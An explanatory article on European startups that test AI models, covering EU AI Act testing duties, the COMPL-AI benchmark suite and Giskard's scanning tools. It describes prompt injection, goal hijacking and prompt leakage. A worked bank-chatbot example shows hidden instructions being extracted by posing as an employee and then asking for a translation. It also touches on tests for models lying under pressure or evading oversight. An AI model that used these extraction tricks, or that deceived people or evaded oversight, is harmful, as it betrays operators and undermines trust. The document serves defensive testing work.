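# Continental European startups that test AI models for robustness, jailbreak resistance and AI Act compliance

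## The firms and what European law asks to be tested

AI testing companies measure how a model, or a product that contains one, behaves when people give it unusual, difficult or hostile inputs. A small group of them started in continental Europe while the European Union was preparing, adopting and beginning to apply the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The best known are LatticeFlow AI in Zurich, and Giskard and PRISM Eval in Paris. Between them, they test for robustness (whether a model still works correctly when its inputs change, by accident or on purpose), resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that make a model produce content it was trained to refuse) and compliance with the Act.

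### Three companies and their neighbours

LatticeFlow AI grew out of ETH Zurich. The company names four founders: Petar Tsankov, the chief executive, Pavol Bielik, the chief technology officer, and the professors Martin Vechev and Andreas Krause. They incorporated it in July 2020, according to top100startups.swiss' *Top 100 2025* (2025), a ranking of Swiss startups. Their research background was partly in formal methods, which are used to prove properties of programs. In 2017 Vechev's group had introduced ERAN, which Startupticker's *LatticeFlow raises 2.8M to enable reliable and trustworthy AI* describes as the first system able to verify large deep learning models. Vechev and Tsankov had also built and sold ChainSecurity, a company that audited programs that run on blockchains. LatticeFlow first offered a platform for making AI models robust, and startup.ch's *LatticeFlow AG* lists Siemens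 and the Swiss Federal Railways as users. The company has since widened its offer, launching a single platform in July 2026 to discover, evaluate and govern AI risk (LatticeFlow AI, 2026).

Alex Combessie, Andrey Avtomonov and Jean-Marie John-Mathews founded Giskard in 2021. Combessie and Avtomonov had worked at Dataiku, a French maker of data-science software, and John-Mathews had been an academic researcher in AI ethics. They began with an open-source library that data scientists could use to check their machine-learning models for errors and bias before deploying them.

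PRISM Eval, founded in 2024, is the youngest of the three. Its founders include Nicolas Miailhe, who previously co-founded the think tank The Future Society, and the researchers Pierre Peigné and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi. Its first product automated the red teaming of large language models, the practice of testing them by trying to make them misbehave.

Several other firms' businesses overlap with these three. QuantPi (Saarbrücken), Validaitor (Karlsruhe) and trail ML (Munich) are German, while Modulos and Lakera started in Zurich. Some sell tests, and others mainly sell governance software or guardrails (software that checks a model's inputs and outputs while it runs and blocks some of them).

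### Testing a model and testing an application

The simplest test has a set of inputs, a model that answers them and a rule for scoring the answers. If the inputs and the rule are fixed, the test is a benchmark, and anyone can run it on two models and compare the scores. Red teaming is less orderly because the tester chooses the next input based on the last answer.

Robustness has a precise meaning for a simple classifier, such as a model that sorts images. A model that gives image x the label f(x) is robust at x, for changes up to a size ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that differs from x by no more than ε. A verifier such as ERAN tries to prove this for every such x′ at once. A test tries only a finite number of them, so it can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Proofs are much harder to get for language models, because these models are far larger and there is no agreed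 measure of distance between sentences under which a jailbreak counts as a "small change" to a harmless request. Customers therefore mostly buy tests for language models, and a test's value depends on how well its makers chose the inputs.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (July 2025) is a voluntary document that tells providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models how they can meet their duties under the Act. Its standard for rigorous evaluation, which is useful for judging such work, requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity concerns the experiment itself, which needs large enough samples, repeated runs and a model that wasn't trained on the test questions. External validity, which is harder to achieve, means that the result reflects how the model behaves outside the test environment. Evaluators are supposed to document how that environment differs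 from real use.

A model and an application built on it can perform very differently in tests, so neither result can be inferred from the other. A bank that builds a customer assistant takes a developer's model and adds standing instructions, a store of documents, guardrails and perhaps access to account data. The model might refuse every request for malware when tested alone, while the assistant discloses one customer's balance to another. A model that is easy to jailbreak may also sit behind a filter that catches its harmful answers. Model tests help people compare models or decide whether to release one, while application tests help the company responsible for the finished product.

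The AI Act regulates AI systems and, separately, general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. It also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or model (or has one developed) and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses a system in its work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out these definitions. It also shows that the Act covers providers who place systems or models on the Union market wherever they are based, so a Swiss provider selling there is covered. The split between systems and models creates two quite different legal routes to testing.

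### High-risk systems: mostly self-assessment

A system can be high-risk under the Act on either of two grounds. The first is a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or biometrics. The second concerns products covered by the Union laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. A system is high-risk on this ground if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires third-party assessment.

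Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Robustness and jailbreak tests fit most obviously under Article 15, which adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

For nearly all the uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider assesses itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the requirements and signs a declaration. Only providers of biometric systems may need an outside assessment. Unless they have fully applied harmonised standards, they must go to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out these assessments.

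For products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which then also covers the AI requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by an outside body if it applies harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, keeps that option only for manufacturers that have also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

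Much therefore depends on the standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. There is therefore no official answer yet to how robust a system must be. A provider can include a startup's test report in its technical file as evidence, but the report does not give the system a presumption of conformity.

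A testing startup can apply to become a notified body itself, and the amended Act has codes for the kinds of AI that a body may assess, including one for generative AI and one for emerging technologies such as AI agents. But notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess and may not do consultancy that conflicts with that role, which is hard to reconcile with selling a provider the tools to repair its own system. Established product-safety bodies also have an advantage. Under the amending regulation, those already notified under one of the relevant product laws can, on certain conditions, assess AI systems now, and have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Even where the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them, is responsible for a third-party assessment, the Commission must entrust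 the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. A startup is therefore more likely to work as a notified body's subcontractor or supply it with software.

### The postponement

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products (Annex I). In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to postpone them. It tied the start to a finding by the Commission that standards and guidance were ready, with a latest possible date for each group. Parliament and Council dropped that condition and wrote fixed dates into the final regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. According to the regulation's recitals, they were postponed because standards were late and member states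 had been slow to set up national authorities.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gained time, leaving in place what she regards as excessive demands on high-risk systems. The delay is unwelcome for companies that sell tests, because customers who would have needed evidence of robustness by August 2026 can put off the purchase by sixteen months or wait for a standard that specifies what to measure.

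A second provision further reduces early demand for testing. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, as are further units of the same type and model. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A provider that launches another kind of high-risk system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes may not need to prepare a conformity assessment for years.

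| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
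| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |

The December 2026 ban covers AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards and for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result. Under the recitals, providers have to consider foreseeable ways around the safeguards, so the provider of an image generator has a reason to find out now how easily users can get past its filters. The recitals also treat red teaming to assess compliance with the ban on this material as a legitimate use, but none of these rules requires an outsider to do it.

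### General-purpose models: the Code and its external evaluators

The postponement did not change the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026). The duties relevant to testing apply to providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The article does not specify who must do the testing. A recital mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", and a provider could satisfy that wording by using its own staff.

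The Code goes further. Under Appendix 3.5, companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own tests. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. A qualified evaluator needs significant expertise in the particular risk, experience of model evaluation and proper information security. The company must provide adequate access, information and time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

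Every signatory to the Code must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Skill at breaking a model's refusals is relevant to all four, because the Code requires evaluations to check whether safety measures hold under adversarial pressure, and names jailbreaking as an example. But that skill is not enough by itself. For example, a biologist still has to judge whether the answer a jailbreak extracts would help someone make a pathogen.

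The duty has two exceptions. The first applies where the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that was on the market before the Code was published or has passed a full risk assessment. The newer model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. A flagship model that beats its predecessors will usually fail the benchmark condition, so the exception is more useful for smaller models and modest updates. It applies to each risk separately, so a provider might need outside testers for cyberattack but not for manipulation.

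The other exception covers a provider that searches for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The provider must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This consequence is mild, and the appendix does not require the AI Office's consent. But the exception becomes harder to invoke as firms like PRISM Eval add to the number of qualified evaluators available.

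The Code provides for a different kind of outside testing after release. Measure 3.5, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in a web edition, has signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the first exception applies. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. These terms are valuable to a small company that wants to publish comparisons of models, but they include no payment for evaluators.

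The market is also limited because the Code is voluntary and potential customers are few. A provider that does not sign the Code may show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets Article 55. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They also warned that, unless the Commission adjusted the computing threshold, it might soon cover hundreds of models, which would create more potential work for evaluators.

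### Duties to test, and who has to buy

The Act seldom obliges anyone to buy from these startups, though it gives them a vocabulary and gives customers a reason to listen. Where it requires an outside assessment, as it does for some biometric systems and some regulated products, a notified body must carry it out. Of these texts, only the Code describes a role that a firm like PRISM Eval could fill under its own name, and the clients there are a handful of very large developers, most of them American, with their own testing teams. Everyone else with a duty to test may do the work in-house, with free tools if they like. Many of the applications that companies deploy, such as an ordinary customer-service chatbot, carry no duty under either route. To sell a test to these companies, a startup has to persuade them that it finds faults they would miss, or that it provides evidence more cheaply than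 their own engineers could.

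## COMPL-AI: turning the AI Act into benchmark scores

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, but the standards that should define this level are late. In October 2024, LatticeFlow AI and two research institutes, ETH Zurich and INSAIT in Sofia, published their own interpretation, called COMPL-AI. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates the Act's legal requirements into measurable properties of a large language model, then assigns existing benchmarks to those properties. Three of LatticeFlow AI's founders (Tsankov, Bielik and Vechev) co-wrote the paper. Anyone can run the software for free.

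### From principles to requirements

COMPL-AI takes its headings from Recital 27 of the Act, which repeats ethical principles from guidelines of 2019. It uses six: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; and social and environmental well-being. It leaves out accountability, which the Act mentions but does not define. A recital explains a law and creates no duties by itself, so the principles only organise the duties, which come from the articles and annexes. COMPL-AI collects the provisions there that bear on language models and sorts them under the six headings.

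This gave 18 technical requirements, each with a tag showing whether it applies to high-risk systems, to all general-purpose models or only to those with systemic risk. The suite covers all three categories because a general-purpose model can become part of a high-risk system, and then both sets of duties apply. Few models will face every requirement, though, and COMPL-AI leaves users to do the legal work of determining which ones apply.

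Twelve of the 18 requirements have benchmarks.

| Requirement | Applies to | Test in the 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and predictability | High-risk, systemic risk | Reworded questions, slightly altered texts, consistency checks |
| Cyberattack resilience | High-risk, systemic risk | Hand-written attack prompts |
| Training data suitability | High-risk, general-purpose | Toxicity and bias in the training data |
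| No copyright infringement | General-purpose | Recall of passages from copyrighted books |
| User privacy protection | High-risk, general-purpose | Recall of personal data |
| Capabilities, performance and limitations | All three | Knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and coding |
| Interpretability | High-risk | Match between the model's confidence and its accuracy |
| Disclosure of AI presence | High-risk, general-purpose | Questions about whether the model is human |
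| Traceability | High-risk, general-purpose | Presence and strength of a watermark |
| Absence of bias | High-risk, general-purpose | Stereotyped answers and completions |
| Absence of discrimination | High-risk, general-purpose | Judgements and recommendations for different groups |
| Harmful content and toxicity | High-risk, general-purpose | Toxic completions, harmful instructions |

COMPL-AI covers four more requirements with forms or summaries. For environmental impact, for example, the provider enters the type and number of chips, their power draw and the training time, and the software calculates the energy use and carbon footprint. The last two requirements, corrigibility and explainability, have no test. Nothing falls under human agency and oversight, because COMPL-AI treats that principle as a demand on the whole system and the people around it, with no technical consequence for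 the model.

### Cyberattack resilience, from article to score

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include inputs designed to make a model err. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity. Guldimann and colleagues combined these obligations into one requirement, cyberattack resilience.

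COMPL-AI tests the model alone, so servers, access rights and filters were out of scope. That left jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads. Two existing benchmarks deal with these. TensorTrust takes its attacks from an online game. Some are meant to make the model abandon its assigned task (goal hijacking), and others to make it reveal its instructions (prompt leakage). LLM RuLES has 14 scenarios in which the model must follow simple rules.

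GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.657 on TensorTrust and 0.88 on LLM RuLES, so its score for the requirement was the average, 0.77. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.312 and 0.23, for an average of 0.27. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.80, because of its 0.84 on TensorTrust. On LLM RuLES it scored 0.76, well below GPT-4 Turbo.

The scores cover much less than the two articles do. Article 15 also deals with attacks on training data, which these prompts don't test. The duty in Article 55 extends to the model's physical infrastructure, so it's largely about theft and intrusion. A model's response to hostile prompts is hardly evidence of protection against either. Even for prompt injection, a fixed list of attacks is limited because a real attacker would adapt to the model's answers.

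### The 2024 results and the averages

In 2024 the authors ran the suite on nine open models and three closed ones. All are old now, but the results illustrate the scoring well. Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The software averages benchmark scores into a score for each requirement, requirement scores into a score for each principle, and principle scores into an overall score.

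| Model | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Fairness and diversity | Well-being | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Yi-34B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
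| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

GPT-4 Turbo's total is (0.83 + 1.00 + 0.71 + 0.68 + 0.98) / 5 = 0.84. Mistral-7B's is (0.40 + 0.99 + 0.61 + 0.64 + 0.98) / 5 = 0.72. The gap looks modest, but the totals don't show that Mistral-7B scored only 0.40 for robustness and safety. That score is the average of 0.27 for cyberattack resilience and 0.53 for robustness and predictability. The 0.53 comes from five benchmarks with very different results. Mistral-7B scored 0.98 when the testers reworded or misspelled knowledge questions, which should not change the answers, but 0.12 on film reviews, where it missed many small edits that changed the meaning.

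The COMPL-AI paper defends equal weights by noting, correctly, that the Act does not rank its requirements, but this is a poor argument for averaging. An average lets low toxicity make up for weak robustness, which the law does not allow because a provider has to meet every requirement that applies to it.

Two of the five principles also barely separate the models, since all 12 scored at least 0.99 on privacy and data and at least 0.96 on well-being. Together these two scores add about 0.39 to every model's total. Without them, GPT-4 Turbo would average 0.74 and Mistral-7B 0.55.

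Missing tests distort the totals further. Some benchmarks would not run on closed models because their developers give outsiders only limited access, and the software leaves the missing scores out of the average. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo on the two transparency requirements where both had scores and the scores differed, with 0.91 against 0.89 for capabilities and 1.00 against 0.97 for disclosing that it is an AI. Its overall transparency score was still lower, at 0.64 against 0.71, because GPT-4 Turbo also had 0.98 for interpretability, which could not be tested on Claude. Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo led by 0.90 to 0.81 on robustness and predictability, but Claude's score rests on two of the five benchmarks, and GPT-4 Turbo was ahead by only about 0.01 on those two.

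Missing results for closed models put open models at a disadvantage. Llama 2-70B scored 0.68 for absence of bias, against 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Much of the difference comes from the RedditBias benchmark, which COMPL-AI ran only on open models and on which Llama 2-70B scored 0.352. On the two bias benchmarks run on both models, Llama 2-70B averaged about 0.84.

Even the order of the models depends on how the scores are averaged. Yi-34B is ahead of Mixtral-8x7B when the five principles are weighted equally (0.75 against 0.74) but behind it when the individual requirements are (0.68 against 0.69). Guldimann and colleagues wrote that they did not want to rank models, but the project has a public leaderboard.

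The scores for single requirements are more useful. Small, older models did worse on robustness, and a model could do well in one area and badly in another. Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.71 on capabilities, among the better open models, but had the lowest interpretability score of all the models. Every model scored poorly on fairness, between 0.37 and 0.63. One of the simplest tests gives a result that a customer can act on without deciding how to combine it with a toxicity score. It put 74 yes/no questions to each model, some of them misleading, to see whether it would deny being human. Three models did so every time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 59% of the time and Yi-34B 36%.

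### What the suite could not measure

The corrigibility requirement comes from Article 7, which mentions how easily people can correct or reverse a system's outcome. The authors found no clear technical definition of corrigibility and no benchmark for it, and they note that it depends heavily on the rest of the system. It is also doubtful that corrigibility belongs among the requirements, because Article 7 sets out what the Commission must consider when it changes the list of high-risk uses and does not order providers to make anything corrigible.

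Explainability has a firmer legal basis. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where applicable, features that help to explain its output. A language model will readily explain its own answer, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached that answer. COMPL-AI identifies no rigorous way to measure this, so it leaves the requirement without a score.

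For interpretability they used a substitute, calibration. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident in a group of answers gets 80% of them right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts N answers into groups by confidence and adds up the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. A low error helps a user decide when to trust the model, but it doesn't explain any particular answer. A person who has to interpret a system's output, such as a recruiter who must justify a rejection, would need that explanation.

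Every model scored 1 on user privacy. The test gives a model some context, such as a person's name, and checks whether it completes the matching private detail, such as an email address. Doing this properly requires knowing what was in the training data. That was unknown for most of the models, so the test used part of the Pile, a public text collection, as an approximation. COMPL-AI attributes the failure to detect any memorisation to the weakness of current benchmarks, so the perfect scores are not evidence that the models protect privacy. The copyright test has the same flaw. It looks for 1,000 passages from copyrighted books in the Pile, and all 12 models scored between 0.98 and 1.00.

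By contrast, every model scored 0 on traceability. Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic text in a way that machines can detect. COMPL-AI looked for a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, but no model came with a testable one. This result is informative about the models of 2024, but it lowers every transparency score. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo would have scored 0.95 on transparency.

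High scores for harmful content also need careful interpretation. One of the two benchmarks sends the model harmful instructions, and the suite then runs the output through a toxicity detector, a tool designed to detect abusive language. A calm, accurate answer to a dangerous request may pass, which could be why Mistral-7B scored 0.99 here but 0.23 on LLM RuLES.

### From scores to legal compliance

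Guldimann and colleagues state on their first page that COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software" and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding. The Commission welcomed the framework, as Tech Monitor reported in *LatticeFlow AI introduces EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI*, but this did not change its status. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, a summary for AI practitioners, rightly calls it unofficial. LatticeFlow AI is less careful when addressing customers, and its *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance* presents COMPL-AI as a free way to evaluate whether generative models comply with the Act.

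The most obvious obstacle is the lack of a pass mark. The COMPL-AI paper acknowledges that, without standards, a score cannot establish whether a model complies. A single pass mark might not make sense anyway, because the appropriate threshold depends on how the model is used. For example, missing a small edit that reverses the meaning of a text is a minor problem in a tool that suggests films but a serious one in a tool that screens job applications.

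Article 15 applies to the system built on a model rather than to the model itself, so a product that puts Mistral-7B behind a good filter might satisfy the article despite the model's score of 0.27.

The paper does contain one outright legal verdict, that none of the models complied with the Act. The authors based it on what developers had disclosed about their training data and methods, not on the benchmarks, and added that nobody could therefore build a high-risk system on these models. This goes too far, because the duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025 and much of the documentation they require never has to be public. LatticeFlow AI's *The EU Code of Practice Explained* notes that this documentation goes to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office. The authors acknowledge that developers might show better compliance if they gave regulators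 information they keep private.

Benchmark scores match the AI Act's requirements most closely where a provider only has to evaluate and report. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to include evaluation results in their technical documentation, though providers of some open models are exempt. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and the metrics used. A provider that runs suitable benchmarks and documents the results has done part of what these articles require, even if the scores are mediocre.

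### The rebuilt version

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt the software on Inspect, the free evaluation framework of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In March 2026 the project's page, *COMPL-AI*, listed 27 benchmarks and described the update as still in progress.

Many of the tests are new. The original suite measured capabilities with five benchmarks, including MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The new list has nine, including harder exam questions, competition mathematics from 2025 and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix faults in real software projects. A new requirement, societal alignment, covers truthfulness and honesty, and one of its tests, MASK, checks whether a model will lie under pressure. Cyberattack resilience still has two benchmarks, LLM RuLES and one for goal hijacking.

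The partners want the tests to remain hard for the strongest models. A benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score close to 1, and once its questions have leaked into training data, a high score may reflect memorization. The new list omits several tests that revealed little in 2024, including those for privacy, copyright and watermarks. Dropping them removes some misleading scores of 1 and 0, but it also leaves the principle of privacy and data governance with no benchmark, although the duties under that principle still apply.

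Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even for a benchmark that appears in both, partly because the software reads multiple-choice answers differently. The old version used the probabilities the model assigned to the options, while the new one has the model write out a full answer. A model may rank the right option highest and then write something else, or it may reason its way to the right answer after initially favoring a wrong one. A rise from, say, 0.70 in the old version to 0.80 in the new one could therefore come entirely from the change in method.

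Scores also depend on the settings. Users can change how many worked examples the model sees before each question, and they can limit the number of questions. The project's quick-start example runs only five questions, which is enough to check that the software works. If a model answers a share p of all possible questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n of them is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8, that is 0.18 with five questions and 0.013 with a thousand. A customer who receives a COMPL-AI score from a supplier should ask for the version, the settings and the number of questions.

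The partners' more ambitious plan is to cover the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice and to organise tests by risk as well as by technical requirement. Only a handful of developers have to address systemic risk, but LatticeFlow AI recommends the chapter as guidance for any provider or deployer that wants to monitor risk well, which would give such tests a wider market.

### LatticeFlow AI's tests of particular models

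LatticeFlow AI also publishes its own tests. *Open GenAI Models Proven Secure for Enterprise Adoption, New Evaluation Shows* (2025) reports on five widely used open models that the company tested with SambaNova, which sells computing for AI. The testers simulated attacks on businesses, such as prompt injection, first against each model alone and then with a filter added to block hostile prompts. Security scores rose from as low as 1.8% to as high as 99.6%. Quality of service, which measures how usable the models remained, stayed above 98%. This matters because a filter could get a perfect security score by blocking every prompt.

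The experiment gets closer to Article 15 than a test of a bare model does, but "proven secure" in the headline overstates the result. The filter stopped nearly all the attacks the testers sent, but attackers who know about a filter will write prompts to get past it. According to the announcement, the protected open models also outperformed closed ones. A fair comparison for buyers would put the closed models behind the same filter. SambaNova had an interest in the result because its customers run open models on its machines.

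In September 2026, LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* introduced a benchmark for political bias in AI models and reported that this bias had grown. None of COMPL-AI's 18 requirements deals specifically with political bias, and the new benchmark seems to respond more to customers' worries than to a particular article of the Act.

### Do benchmarks cover the risks in the Code?

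Any benchmark suite that extends to the Code of Practice has to address an objection from *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025). The paper examines how many of 194,955 benchmark questions relate to the systemic risks the Code names. The questions come from six benchmarks that large developers often cite when they release a model: MMLU, BBQ, TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, BIG-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam.

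The researchers used the Code's list of 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, marking every capability and propensity that each question tested. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched most closely, to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

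On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research. The researchers then worked out which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the Code's four risks and added up the questions for each risk.

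| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulation, persuasion, deception) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading oversight) |

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading because it consists almost entirely of questions on hallucination and bias, and a question with two labels counts twice. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, deal directly with manipulation, persuasion or deception, so this risk is hardly better covered than the rest. Some labels also look wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to deploy the model harmfully, which is odd for a set of difficult exam questions. The experts' sample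 had included only 30 questions from that benchmark. Without this label, the share for weapons would fall by about half. Both errors overstate how well the benchmarks cover these risks, so correcting them would strengthen the main finding.

Counting questions is a crude way to measure coverage, since 50 well-made questions on pathogens could be more useful than 50,000 on general knowledge. This limitation doesn't affect the finding for categories with no questions at all. Prandi and colleagues concede that specialists carry out other, often confidential, evaluations for developers. They conclude that public benchmarks are not sufficient evidence on their own, and they want regulators to look at red teaming and monitoring as well.

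The study does not examine COMPL-AI, but their benchmarks overlap. The 2024 suite used MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA, and the rebuilt one has BBQ, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. COMPL-AI covers robustness to small changes in the input better than the six benchmarks do. The researchers found no systematic tests of this in their material, while COMPL-AI has included them, along with attack prompts, from the beginning. MASK adds some testing of deception, and SWE-bench Verified adds some testing of independent work with tools.

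On the most dangerous capabilities, though, the criticism applies in full to the March 2026 list. None of its 27 benchmarks is dedicated to weapons, self-replication or evading oversight. The tests under "cyberattack resilience" measure how well a model withstands attacks, whereas the Code addresses the risk that a model helps carry them out. A developer with duties under Article 55 could run the whole suite and still have almost nothing to report on three of the four risks.

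The objection is much weaker for high-risk systems. A company that sells software for screening job applicants has to show that the software is accurate, robust and secure, which depends little on whether the underlying model could design a pathogen.

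## Giskard: scanning applications and comparing models

Giskard's open-source library tests whole applications, while COMPL-AI tests a language model on its own. Giskard also publishes Phare, a benchmark that compares models from different developers.

### How a scan works

The library, now in its third version, offers two kinds of scan. The vulnerability scan looks for safety and security failures, such as prompt injection and harmful content. The quality scan looks for wrong answers in applications that draw on a collection of documents (retrieval-augmented generation).

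To run a vulnerability scan, the user gives Giskard a function that passes a message to the application and returns its reply, a short description of what the application does, and the languages to test. A quality scan also needs the documents. Neither scan needs access to the application's code, so users can run them on a bare model, a chatbot or an agent (an application that can also take actions, such as looking up an account).

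Components called generators then produce the test cases. Giskard's *Generators* calls each test case a scenario, which consists of a message or short conversation and the checks used to judge the reply. A language model writes some scenarios to fit the description, and others use stored attacks. According to Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities*, the vulnerability scan has seven generators, which correspond to risks on a top-ten list from OWASP, a software security foundation. Some attacks consist of one message, while in others the attacking model continues the attack over several turns.

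A second language model, the judge, reads each reply and decides whether the application failed. Giskard's *LLM Vulnerabilities* justifies this approach for version 2 on the grounds that recognising a bad answer is generally easier than writing a good one. Some tests need no judge, such as one in version 2 that adds a long string of invisible control characters to an ordinary question and measures how much the answer changes.

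The final report groups failures by type of threat or, in a quality scan, by the part of the application at fault. Users can save the scenarios and run them again whenever they change the software.

Giskard rewrote the library in 2026. Messiaen and Berenstein (2026) explain in *Announcing Giskard OSS v3* that version 2 stored everything as tables, which worked poorly for long conversations. The rewrite dropped the automatic scan for models that work on tabular data, such as credit-scoring models. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the new version is less convenient for some companies that have a legal reason to test. They can write their own checks or keep using version 2.

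### An example: a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank has a chatbot that answers customers' questions using the bank's published documents. According to the bank's fee list, replacing a lost card costs €10, but replacing a stolen card is free if the customer sends a police report within 30 days.

In a quality scan, a model generates the question "What does it cost to replace a stolen card?" from this passage. The chatbot replies that it is free. A groundedness check, which tests whether the documents support the answer, might pass this because the passage contains the word "free". A check against a full reference answer should fail it because the chatbot left out the police report. The result therefore depends on both the chatbot and which check the bank chose.

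For the vulnerability scan, the bank describes the chatbot as a customer-service assistant that answers questions about fees and accounts. The attacking model asks about card fees, then poses as a bank employee and requests the chatbot's hidden instructions. The chatbot refuses, but it complies when asked to translate the same instructions into French, and the judge records a disclosure of information.

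Suppose the scan ran 20 scenarios and reported three failures. An engineer reads them and finds that one isn't a real failure, because the judge wrongly marked down a polite refusal for not giving a phone number. The engineer fixes the other two faults and reruns the saved scenarios.

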